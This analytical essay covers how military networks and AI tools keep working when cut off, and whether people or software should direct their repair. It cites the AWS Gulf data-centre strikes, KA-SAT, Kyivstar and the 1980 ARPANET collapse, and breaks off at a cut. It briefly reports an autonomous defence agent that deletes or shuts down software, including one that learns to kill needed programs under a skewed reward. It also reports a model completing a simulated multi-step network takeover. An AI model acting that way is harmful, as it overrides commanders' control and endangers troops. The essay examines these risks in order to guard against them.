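A unit that has lost all its communication channels still needs permission to act. Under mission command, a doctrine shared by the US Army and many of its allies, commanders explain the purpose of an order and leave much of the method to subordinates. Suppose a company has orders to hold a ridge until 06:00, and at 04:00 the enemy goes around the ridge towards a bridge. If the order gave no reason, the company may stay where it is. If the order added "so that the enemy can't reach the bridge while the brigade crosses", the company commander has grounds to move and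 block the road.

Chan and colleagues say that commanders must delegate authority before a planned break, taking into account how long the separation will last. This delegation can also cover repairs. A cut-off command post can move its services between surviving machines if its orders specify which services matter most.

### From a large remote model to none

Local data and authority may not be enough to keep a unit working when it is cut off if it depends on an AI model in a distant data centre. A fallback plan for AI therefore resembles a PACE plan, with smaller models on nearer machines as backups.

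| Where the model runs | What it needs | What the unit loses at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Large model in a remote data centre | Long-distance link | Nothing |
| Medium model on a command-post server | Local network and generator | Some knowledge and reasoning ability, and new data from outside |
| Small model on a vehicle or laptop | Battery or vehicle power | More of that ability, capacity for many users and for long documents |
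| No model | Trained staff, maps and written procedures | Fast search and automatic analysis |

Much of the difference in size comes from memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up four gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop.

Running a model locally is also much easier than updating it. Chan and colleagues note that training needs large amounts of raw or historical data near the computers doing it. A cut-off unit may therefore keep using a model that was not trained on the enemy's new camouflage. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, who runs the edge-AI company Scaleout, says its disconnected nodes keep using the last approved model and save their detections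 until a link returns. He warns that uncontrolled retraining during a mission would make a model hard to trust. He also says Scaleout's perception software ran without a connection at −18°C in a public demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors.

Special Operations Command Pacific is working with Amazon Web Services to plan computing clusters that would each serve a few thousand troops, in place of larger nodes meant for whole divisions, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). The partners first assumed that most AI work would happen in the cloud, but came to think that smaller models could do useful work in the field. The article gives no test results.

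Most claims for small military models come from people who sell them. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, a press release from August 2026, announces a language model that runs without a cloud. The company claims that the model cuts error rates by up to 37% on six Army benchmarks that the two organizations created together. Those scores don't show how well the model would perform with hours-old data from a damaged network.

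### The Marine Corps and networks without a cloud

The US Marine Corps expects to operate from small islands within range of enemy missiles, so disconnection is a central concern. A Marine cyber official told Breaking Defense (2023) that small segmented networks could help a force rebuild after taking hits, with the cloud to follow in time. Project Dynamis, which the Corps formally established in September 2025, is now its main effort to modernise command and control with AI.

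The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) describes tests in March 2026 of what it calls a self-healing mesh network. It also describes work on ways for lower-level units to use data from the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command platform, over poor links. It reports time savings in clearing airspace but gives no results for a unit operating without a cloud.

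SIGNAL Media's *Project Dynamis Is Rewriting How Marines Fight and Share Data* (2026) describes hardware that could let units keep working when cut off. The project uses rugged servers the size of carry-on luggage, each running software that used to need several separate boxes. By the time the article was published, the team had completed seven rounds of tests, each lasting 10 to 15 days.

In July 2026, the software company Ditto announced that the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis would evaluate its product. According to ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* (2026), the company says its software links devices directly over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mesh radios and keeps their data synchronised without a central server. Public accounts of the evaluation describe its plans but give no results. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI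 tools running* reports that it was hard to establish whether earlier Marine tests had ever cut off the cloud. It also quotes a former leader of the project who said in 2024 that the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its forces would fail without cloud computing.

A unit with local data and a local model still can't open either if the server that checks passwords is across a broken link. In ExecutiveBiz's *USMC Sets Bar Above FY27 Zero Trust Mandate, Says Top Official* (2026), Jeffery Hurley, the Marine Corps' acting director for networks, says the Corps is prioritising systems that check users and devices locally. He also wants security tools that don't need a constant connection to a central server.

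### Old information, conflicting orders and weaker models

A cut-off unit can act quickly on information that is no longer true. Kaluderovic (2026), in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, describes a hypothetical attack in which 800 Ukrainian drones lose their cloud connection after 18 minutes and keep following their old instructions while the Russian artillery moves away. Position reports lose their value quickly because the area where a moving vehicle could be quadruples when the time since the last report doubles.

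Supporters of local operation can reply that any disconnected unit has old information, whatever its design, and that local sensors keep at least some of it current. The software can mark each old position with a growing circle instead of a fixed symbol. For drones, Hellander proposes a failsafe approved before the mission, such as continuing a limited task, returning, holding or landing. These measures reduce the danger, but they also mean that the unit does less the longer it is cut off.

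Units acting on their own initiative can also get in each other's way. If the company in the earlier example leaves its ridge to protect the bridge, the brigade's artillery may fire on the road it has just occupied. Commanders can limit this with boundaries that no unit may cross without contact, areas where nobody may fire, and an end time for each delegation. Tighter limits prevent more accidents but leave less room for the initiative that mission command depends on. Orders also need serial numbers, so that a delayed message can't replace a newer instruction. Merging two conflicting orders as if they were lists of vehicles could produce a plan that no commander chose.

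Whether a weaker local model is good enough depends on the task. A small model that recognises vehicles in images may be adequate, while one that drafts a plan from incomplete reports may invent what is missing. Defense One reports that Anthropic raised the same concern about large models when it argued against battlefield use of its tools. The interface should at least show which model produced an answer, because users may otherwise trust the local model as much as the one in the data centre.

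Staff also need practice working without any model. Bala Selvam, the chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, took away his colleagues' computers and gave them whiteboards, Defense One reports. He returned each tool only when someone could name the task that needed it. He wanted to find out what software the command used, but a similar exercise could show which tasks its staff can still do when all their computers fail.

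## The case for keeping reorganisation under human direction

After heavy damage, a network may not have enough capacity for all the units that can still reach it. Suppose a strike leaves a brigade with one satellite link of 50 kilobits per second. One battalion is under attack and needs 40 kilobits per second for drone images and fire requests. Another is evacuating wounded soldiers and needs 30 to coordinate its helicopters. Software can calculate how much traffic each split would deliver, but that doesn't determine which battalion should wait.

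Supporters of human direction argue that a responsible person should decide how a network reorganises, because the decision affects the command of forces as much as the configuration of the network. Shanahan (2024), in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, quotes a US definition of command and control that begins with "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". A reorganisation can change who holds that authority in practice. If software moves a brigade's command services to a battalion post, the officer there may become the only one who can reach the whole brigade, although nobody appointed that officer to lead it.

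Designers of automatic repair can reply that people already direct it when they rank the traffic by importance. In the earlier six-node example, changing the importance of air warnings changed which link the software restored. This reply is good as long as whoever set the ranking foresaw the situation.

### How the Army moved a theatre's network

The US Army's Network Enterprise Technology Command (NETCOM) made a decision of this kind before Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Lawrence (2026), in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*, reports that NETCOM moved network and command services from Southwest Asia to Europe. The European theatre could then take over the network workload of units in the Middle East if Iran hit their communications sites. NETCOM's commander, Maj. Gen. Jacqueline McPhail, said nobody had done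 this before and called it a "digital passage of lines", after the manoeuvre in which one unit moves through another's position.

The 12-Day War of 2025 prompted the preparations. Attacks during that war hit the network of another US service, which McPhail did not name. NETCOM then had to identify the sites critical to US Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East. These included a data centre that provides most of the theatre's network and security services, and a satellite communications hub. The two commands held exercises to work out where the satellite capability should go if an attack knocked out those sites.

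According to a NETCOM spokesperson, the transfer included bandwidth allocations, cloud services and configuration privileges. Configuration privileges determine who may change the network, so the Army was moving authority as well as data. Each theatre had its own network design, and NETCOM had to replicate the Middle Eastern one in Europe. Staff from the regional cyber centre in Southwest Asia moved to Europe to run it. McPhail's greatest concern was that supporting a theatre about to fight might take capacity from another.

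Nothing had failed yet, so no failure detector could have triggered this transfer. It depended on knowing that a war might come and on judging what Europe could spare. Iranian attacks later damaged US communications sites in the Gulf, but the spokesperson declined to say whether the Army used the backup. The case is therefore good evidence that people can arrange such a move in advance, but it does not show how well the backup performs in a war.

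McPhail wants future transfers to be "nearly seamless", and NETCOM has begun applying the lessons to Europe and the Pacific. The Army started with nearly 70 separate networks to unify, which makes it harder to copy one into another theatre. According to AFCEA, McPhail has also asked industry for a digital twin of the Army's network, a software copy on which staff could rehearse changes.

### Agents that act alone

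The best-known argument for letting software act without waiting for people comes from *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture*, which US Army scientist Alexander Kott and his colleagues first released in 2018 for a NATO research group. They expect enemy malware to get inside tactical networks. A vehicle or drone will rarely carry a cyber specialist, and jamming or radio silence will often cut it off from specialists elsewhere. The malware may also act faster than a person could respond. Kott and his colleagues conclude that each machine needs its own software agent that can recognise an attack, plan a response and carry it out.

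Drones have a similar weakness. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that most of them fall or drift off course once they lose the link to their operator.

Kott and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could break the computer it is defending, disable important software or delete data. They argue that commanders must weigh this danger against the death and destruction the enemy may cause if the agent does nothing. Their design lets a person observe and redirect the agent when a link exists. It allows destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the agent's own computer and under rules of engagement.

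In *Autonomous Cyberdefense Introduces Risk* (2021), Ligo, Kott and Linkov warned that autonomous defence can cause functional, safety, security and ethical harm. They looked for ways to manage it through the agent's training, the feedback it receives and the constraints on its actions. For example, an agent that loses points only for missed intrusions may learn to shut down any program that looks unusual, which could include the program a vehicle under fire uses to request help.

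This argument is strongest for machines with nobody aboard. A company that loses touch with its brigade still has a commander who can decide which local services to keep, but who may not be able to judge a technical diagnosis. The argument also supports only partial automatic reorganisation. An agent that deletes malware from its own vehicle doesn't change the rest of the brigade's network, whereas moving the brigade's command services affects every unit that uses them.

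### How fast attacks move

Attacks could spread faster than people could respond long before modern AI. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, the number of infections could have doubled 21 times while an operator took three minutes to approve a block.

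Slammer repeated a single attack, whereas AI agents can choose their next step based on what they find. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The result is strong evidence that a model can link many stages of an attack without a person directing each one, but much weaker evidence of how many minutes defenders of a military network would have to respond.

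*Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) describes a Pentagon exercise in which an imaginary enemy used AI to launch attacks faster than people could respond. The Army planned to test defensive tools within 30 to 90 days. The exercise's organisers wrote the speed of the attacks into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that a real enemy would attack that fast.

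The case for immediate automatic action also depends on the kind of damage. It is stronger for isolating an infected machine than for replacing one that a missile has hit, because a worm keeps spreading while an officer decides what to do. A destroyed server gets no worse while the officer considers where to move its services, although the units that need them have to wait.

### Seconds, minutes and weeks

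Suppose an officer needs three minutes to approve a change: half a minute to read the alert, one minute to check which units it affects, one minute to consult the operations officer, and half a minute to reply. A change across a whole theatre might take four hours to approve because more commanders have to agree.

| Change | Without approval | With approval | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route traffic around a dead relay | 6 seconds | 3 minutes 6 seconds | Outage lasts 31 times as long |
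| Switch to a standby that already has the data | 30 seconds | 3 minutes 30 seconds | Outage lasts 7 times as long |
| Restart a service elsewhere after a five-minute wait | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | None, if the officer decides during the wait |
| Move a theatre's services | 2 weeks | 2 weeks and 4 hours | Transfer takes about 1% longer |

The six seconds is OLSR's default time for dropping a neighbour that has gone silent. The five minutes is the usual default wait in Kubernetes between losing contact with a machine and replacing the programs that ran on it. The other times are assumptions, and public accounts of the NETCOM transfer don't give its duration.

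Routing clearly can't wait for approval of each change. Whether failover can wait depends on the service, since three extra minutes may be acceptable for a map service but not for air-defence warnings. The time needed for approval hardly matters for a theatre transfer.

The delay gets worse when several proposals arrive at once. If a strike prompts 20 proposals and one officer spends three minutes on each, the last decision takes an hour to arrive, and by then the network may have changed again. Grouping related changes into one plan would help, as long as the officer can still see which units each change affects.

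A simple comparison shows when approval is worth its delay. Let p be the chance that the proposed change is wrong, c the share of wrong changes that the officer catches, H the minutes of service lost to a wrong change, and t the minutes of service lost while waiting. Approval saves more service than it costs if

p × c × H > t

Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong and the officer catches 60% of those. If a bad route interrupts service for ten minutes, approval prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 minutes of interruption per proposal, far less than the three minutes it takes. If wrongly moving a brigade's command services interrupts them for 300 minutes, approval prevents an average of nine minutes and is worth the wait. The formula leaves out good proposals that the officer wrongly rejects, so it slightly overstates the benefit of approval.

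It also shows the advantage of acting before an attack. While the old service still works, waiting causes no loss of service, so t is zero. NETCOM's planners had this advantage and would have lost much of it if they had started after the first missile struck.

### Approval in advance

People can keep control of fast repairs by approving them before they are necessary. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argues that AI is most effective when it helps people understand a situation before they make a decision or approve AI agents to act for them. Applied to networks, this means that a commander could sign a set of limits before the battle and let the software act freely within them. A brigade's limits might look like this:

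| Change | What the software may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Reroute traffic | Use any surviving path |
| Move a service | Use five listed machines and inform the duty officer |
| Drop traffic | Hold back map images and supply reports for up to 30 minutes |
| Isolate a machine that may be compromised | Cut it off for ten minutes, then restore it unless an officer extends the isolation |
| Move command of a battalion or brigade | Nothing: the next higher commander decides |

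The commander remains responsible for the limits, and the duty officer for watching how the software acts within them. The permission should expire at a set time, because limits that suit a defence may be dangerous during an attack. The permission also needs a rule for when the software can't reach the duty officer. The software might then keep rerouting traffic but stop moving services after the second move.

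Small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the software isolates a battalion's three radios one after another, for ten minutes each. Each isolation is within the rule for a single machine, but if the battalion needs all three radios to stay in contact, the brigade loses contact with it for half an hour. The commander therefore also needs to limit the combined effect, for example by requiring approval before any unit loses its last link. Only a person can decide which changes to forbid, although technical controls can then block some of them.

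An enemy who learns the limits may also exploit them. If the software isolates any machine that shows certain signs of intrusion, an attacker could get healthy machines isolated by forging those signs. Requiring human approval for any further isolations after the second in an hour would restrict this attack but slow the response to a real outbreak.

### Operators who approve whatever the machine proposes

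Approval adds little protection if the operator accepts almost every proposal. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

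In the brigade example, approval is worthwhile only if the officer catches more than a fifth of the errors, since 0.05 × 0.2 × 300 is three minutes. The students caught about a third, which would be enough, but an officer with 20 requests and little sleep might do worse. The students were not trained network staff, so their results can't establish a figure for a command post.

Real operations have produced the same problem. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. A person could have stopped the engagement but had little time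 or independent information with which to judge whether to do so.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off as knowledge increased. The participants came from the general public, but the result suggests that short courses that teach officers only how to operate a repair tool could lead them to rely on it too heavily.

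Instructors could measure the problem by adding wrong proposals to an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. The software could begin each request with the consequences of the change, such as "B Company will lose contact for 20 minutes", instead of a list of new routes. Asking the officer to state a preferred plan before seeing the software's might encourage independent judgement, although it would take more time.

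Supervision can also fail if nobody organises it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage this. The Pentagon division that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. A network that depends on a person watching the software would also need trained staff, though the survey did not single out network repair.

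### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The best-known US policy on human control of military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not govern software that reroutes messages or moves a map service.

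The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon that can't stay within those limits and has lost its link would therefore have to stop. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but it has no separate rule for lost communications. An autonomous weapon that remains within its limits therefore does not have to stop merely because its link has failed.

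The 2012 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when communications failed. It also listed degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The 2023 edition kept that list but dropped the explicit rule.

The directive normally requires senior Pentagon officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It waives this review for some supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided an operator can still intervene. This exemption resembles advance approval for network repair, and its reasoning could extend to a network under rapid attack, but a commander can't cite it as authority for automatic repair.

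The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered another update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left enough time to study the risks and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by AI target recommendations. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No published revision had surfaced by early December.

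CSIS wants the revised directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Under CSIS's proposed definition, the directive would cover a program that responded to the loss of a missile launcher by choosing new targets for the remaining launchers and firing them without further human input, but probably not one that only restored a radio link. According to CSIS, NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their results and correct them. Depending on how the Pentagon applies this requirement, it could matter more for network repair than the directive.

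Another Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, is more relevant to network software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that it requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. The rule covers software development, including scripts, but it is less clear whether it would apply to a repair agent that writes a script during a battle and needs to run it at once.

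## Does wartime damage match what backup plans assume?

Backup plans often assume that failures are independent, so that losing one site makes losing another no more likely. This is reasonable for worn-out disks and most fires, but it's a poor assumption in war because an enemy can choose to attack the original and its backups together.

### What one shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a service runs at three sites, needs two of them, and each site has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing two or more is

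3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

If there is also a 0.5% chance of a single attack that hits two of the sites, the total chance of a double loss rises to about 0.53%. Losing two sites to the attack is about 17 times more likely than losing them by coincidence. If the attack is equally likely to hit any pair, the risk to each site rises only from 1% to about 1.3%, so an engineer who checked the sites one at a time could easily overlook the change.

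Extra copies don't remove this danger if they share it. Reliability engineers often use a simple model in which a share β of each site's risk p comes from causes that destroy every site at once. The chance of losing all n sites is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the chance of losing all three sites is about 0.1%, a thousand times what it would be if the sites failed independently. With ten sites it is still 0.1%, because the first term doesn't depend on n. To reduce the risk, designers have to put at least one copy beyond the reach of the shared cause.

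### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres, physically separate from the other zones. A region's zones all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP reporter Kelvin Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*. AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone.

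In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain. The main entries in the public incident log of AWS (2026) are as follows, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 12:51 | AWS begins investigating faults in the UAE |
| 1 March, 14:09 | Most services have moved traffic away from zone 2 |
| 1 March, 17:41 | AWS reports that "objects" struck the data centre and started a fire |
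| 2 March, 05:56 | AWS begins investigating faults in Bahrain |
| 2 March, 05:59 | AWS begins investigating further faults in the UAE |
| 2 March, 06:46 | AWS confirms the loss of power in a second UAE zone, zone 3 |
| 3 March, 00:19 | AWS attributes the damage in both countries to drones |
| 30 April | AWS says Bahrain is unavailable and the UAE unreliable, and expects repairs to take several months |
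| 15 September | AWS declares data in Bahrain and in UAE zone 2 unrecoverable |

The backup plan worked after the first strike. S3 continued normally, and AWS said that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. The second loss exceeded the design limit, and S3 and the database service DynamoDB began to fail at high rates. Customers couldn't start new servers anywhere in the region, although existing ones in zone 1 kept running.

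The AWS log also shows why the cause of a failure can matter for repair. Once an enemy is attacking a region, the nearest standby may be the next target. AWS first described a "localized power issue" and advised customers to use the region's other zones. That was sensible advice for a power fault, but a customer who moved to zone 3 would have had problems again about 17 hours after the first notice. Automatic failover to the nearest working zone could have had the same result.

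The same event could also disable both the main equipment and the standby equipment inside the buildings. Firefighters cut power to the first data centre and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it. Water used against the fires caused further damage. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, citing Business Insider, reports more than an inch of water in one data centre and the loss of over a dozen server racks.

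About 60 services were down in the first days, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS's full list for the UAE has more than 100 entries. It includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and several tools that customers would need for repair:

- **Monitoring:** CloudWatch, which tracks whether services are working.
- **Control:** the web console and command-line tools, which customers use to start and move programs.
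- **Recovery:** AWS Backup and Elastic Disaster Recovery.

Moving to a healthy zone was difficult even before the second UAE loss. Extra demand slowed the creation of new servers. For about 13 hours after the first notice, customers also had trouble moving network addresses from dead machines to working ones, so users' requests could still go to a dead machine after its replacement was running.

### How long recovery took

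AWS tried to restore some services with software while the buildings were still out of action. By 3 March, customers could store new files in S3 and read them back, but full access to older files required repairing the damaged equipment. AWS worked on S3 and DynamoDB first because many other services depend on them.

By then AWS was urging customers to restore their systems from remote backups in the United States, Europe or Asia. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz. Some customers could not legally do this, even if a foreign data centre had room for them. Christian (2026) points out in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside their own country. Armed forces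 have similar rules for secret data, and they need to settle any exceptions before a war.

In Bahrain, the first zone failed on 2 March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. Most customers had moved out by then. Two losses can defeat a backup plan even when they are weeks apart, if the second happens before the first is repaired.

Suppose each of the two remaining zones has a 1% chance of failing per month, independently of the other. If repairing the first zone takes a day, the chance of another loss in that time is about 0.07%. If it takes six months, the chance is

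1 − 0.99¹² = 11%.

In a war, the monthly risk may also be far above 1%, and continued fighting can delay repairs.

Six months after the first strike, AWS was still working to recover UAE zones 1 and 3, although zone 1 had kept running in March. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain region had a firm date for full recovery, and for Bahrain AWS promised only a further update in early 2027.

The UAE is considering underground buildings, blast-resistant buildings and dispersed sites for a large AI data-centre project, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Dispersal would force an enemy to hit more targets, but it wouldn't put the sites out of range. The damaged sites in Dubai and Bahrain were already nearly 500 kilometres apart.

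Using a second cloud company might not help either, if it operates in the same area. *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that in late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard listed 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and the UAE's G42. Christian's example of a safer arrangement puts the second provider in Europe.

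### What is not known about military effects

The public record doesn't show whether these strikes weakened any military operation. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports that the US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and possibly other systems, but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Iranian state media said Iran hit the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence work. This gives Iran's stated motive but doesn't establish that military programs were running there.

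Press reports also described hits on satellite communications terminals at the US naval base in Bahrain, the headquarters of the Fifth Fleet. Public accounts don't establish how much traffic these terminals carried, what replaced them or how long that took. Ships have their own satellite antennas, so losing the shore terminals wouldn't necessarily cut off their communications, but it could cut off their access to services that run at the base.

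The base and the data centres were within range of the same enemy. A command that kept its main server at one and its standby at the other could have lost both in a single campaign. NETCOM moved services to Europe before the war as a precaution against this kind of loss.

### Failures that distance does not prevent

Systems hundreds of kilometres apart can also fail together if they share software or a control centre. Three failures in satellite and mobile networks that Ukraine relied on show how this happens.

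| Case | What failed together | Substitute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe | Land lines, then Starlink | Land lines were already working; the first Starlink terminals came after four days |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Mobile service for about 24 million subscribers | SIM cards from rival operators | Same day for many users; about eight days for full restoration |
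| Starlink, July 2025 | Satellite internet worldwide, including along Ukraine's front line | Operations without live video | Service returned after about 2.5 hours |

On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the network that managed modems for KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, but the satellite was undamaged. In Germany, the operator of about 5,800 wind turbines lost its remote connection to them, although the turbines kept generating electricity.

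Viasat said the attack did not affect the aircraft and government customers it managed directly. They used the same satellite as the affected customers, but separate management protected them. Viasat's main remedy for other customers was to replace their modems, which was slow. By the end of March, it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors.

Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described the attack as a huge loss of communications. He later explained that the army relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite service as a backup. If that is right, the attack destroyed the backup while the main system kept working. The loss could still have been serious if Russia had cut the land lines at the same time.

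The attackers in the Kyivstar case had been inside the company's network for months. They wiped thousands of virtual servers and damaged the core, the central systems that identify subscribers and connect their calls. Radio masts across the country were intact but could do little without the core. Some air-raid sirens near Kyiv also stopped working.

Since 2022, Ukraine's operators had backed each other up by letting subscribers use a rival network when their own failed. This did not help Kyivstar's customers at first, because the rival networks had their own masts but relied on Kyivstar's failed core to confirm customers' identities. Many people bought new SIM cards instead.

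Illia Vitiuk, who then headed the cyber department of Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attack had little effect on the military, which did not depend on the civilian operators. His account is useful, but a government at war has reasons to play down its losses.

The Starlink outage on 24 July 2025 had no known attacker. The company blamed a failure of internal software that runs its core network, so a second Starlink terminal would not have kept a unit connected. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that service was down along the whole front and that units flew missions without video feeds and used strike drones for reconnaissance. His account shows that operations continued in a weaker form, but it doesn't include how many missions failed or whether anyone died as a result.

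### What the four views can claim

Supporters of fixed rules can cite the first 17 hours in the UAE, when the storage system survived the loss it was built to survive. It failed only when the damage exceeded that limit, which people planning mainly for accidents had set. Designers could keep the same quorum rule and place the copies differently. Three of a record's five copies must agree, so no single threatened area should hold more than two. If three areas hold two, two and one, at least three copies remain after the loss of any one area.

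This protection slows every change. Light in a fibre cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least one millisecond between sites 100 kilometres apart and at least 50 milliseconds between sites 5,000 kilometres apart. A 50-millisecond delay may be acceptable for assigning guns to targets but too long for software that changes the same record hundreds of times a second. The distant copies also need working links, which an enemy can attack separately.

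These cases provide almost no evidence about learned reconfiguration, because none of the public accounts mentions a trained policy that chose the repairs. Such a policy might have helped allocate scarce servers after the first strike, when demand rose in the healthy zones. But engineers could work out that storage should come first by checking a list of the services that depend on it, and no policy could have recovered files whose only copies were in a destroyed building.

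The Starlink outage is the best evidence that units need to be able to work when cut off. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company's software combines video from Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that relying on cloud services to command units was a huge risk and called for local systems that work without the internet. Local data and small local models would meet this need, but local hardware may still depend on a distant service. The AWS list of affected services includes Outposts, equipment that customers install in their own buildings but manage through an AWS region.

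People made substitutions that no repair program could make. Two days after the KA-SAT attack, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, and Musk switched it on the same day. AWS customers in Bahrain had weeks to decide whether to leave, and most of them left. These cases support having people direct large moves when there is time. They don't show that people would choose better than software in the first few minutes, when AWS was still describing a power fault.

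The public record also covers civilian failures better than military ones. Failures that stop bank cards and phone calls reach the press within hours, while an army has good reason to hide a damaged command post and the backup that replaced it. These cases show that shared causes can defeat separate backups, but planners can't use them to set β for a military network.

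## Can a network's own repairs bring it down?

Automatic repairs have disabled large networks that were not under attack. The best accounts come from research and commercial networks, because comparable military reports are rarely public. The cases below therefore show how repairs can go wrong in a command network, but not how often they do.

### The ARPANET, October 1980

The ARPANET was a research network funded by the US Defense Department and a predecessor of the internet. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains how the network became unusable for several hours on 27 October 1980. Its switching computers, called IMPs, each broadcast a status update at least once a minute, listing their working neighbours and the delay on each link. The other IMPs stored the latest update and passed it on, so news of a broken link normally crossed the network in about a tenth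 of a second.

To recognise the latest update, the IMPs compared sequence numbers, which ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. Update n counted as later than update m if

n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32.

The second condition makes update 2 later than update 62. The rule works as long as the numbers in circulation are close together. But IMP 50 and its neighbour, IMP 29, both had faulty hardware, and one of them apparently lost single bits while resending update 44:

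| Sequence number | In binary |
|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 |
| 40 | 101000 |
| 8 | 001000 |

Under the rule, 44 was later than 40, 40 was later than 8, and 8 was later than 44, so the updates kept replacing one another. The IMPs passed on every replacement. They used most of their processing time and memory to handle three versions of one report from a machine that was no longer on the network.

The designers had included safeguards. A checksum protected each update in transit, but an IMP rebuilt any update it had to resend from a table in memory, and the software didn't check the table every time. No IMP could create more than a dozen updates a minute, but this limit didn't apply to old updates that were still circulating. The operators had turned off a hardware check for lost bits because it raised too many false alarms. The overload left some IMPs with no free memory to receive their neighbours'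 "hello" messages, so they declared working links dead.

Engineers restarted several IMPs, which worked well until they rejoined the network and received the bad updates again. Within an hour, the engineers knew they could fix the problem by making every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Sending out such an instruction normally took minutes, but now it took hours because the engineers could control most IMPs only through the failed network. To prevent a repeat, they planned to change "≤" to "<" in the rule. Since 40 and 8 differ by exactly 32, neither would then count as later than the other, and the cycle would end.

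### AT&T, January 1990

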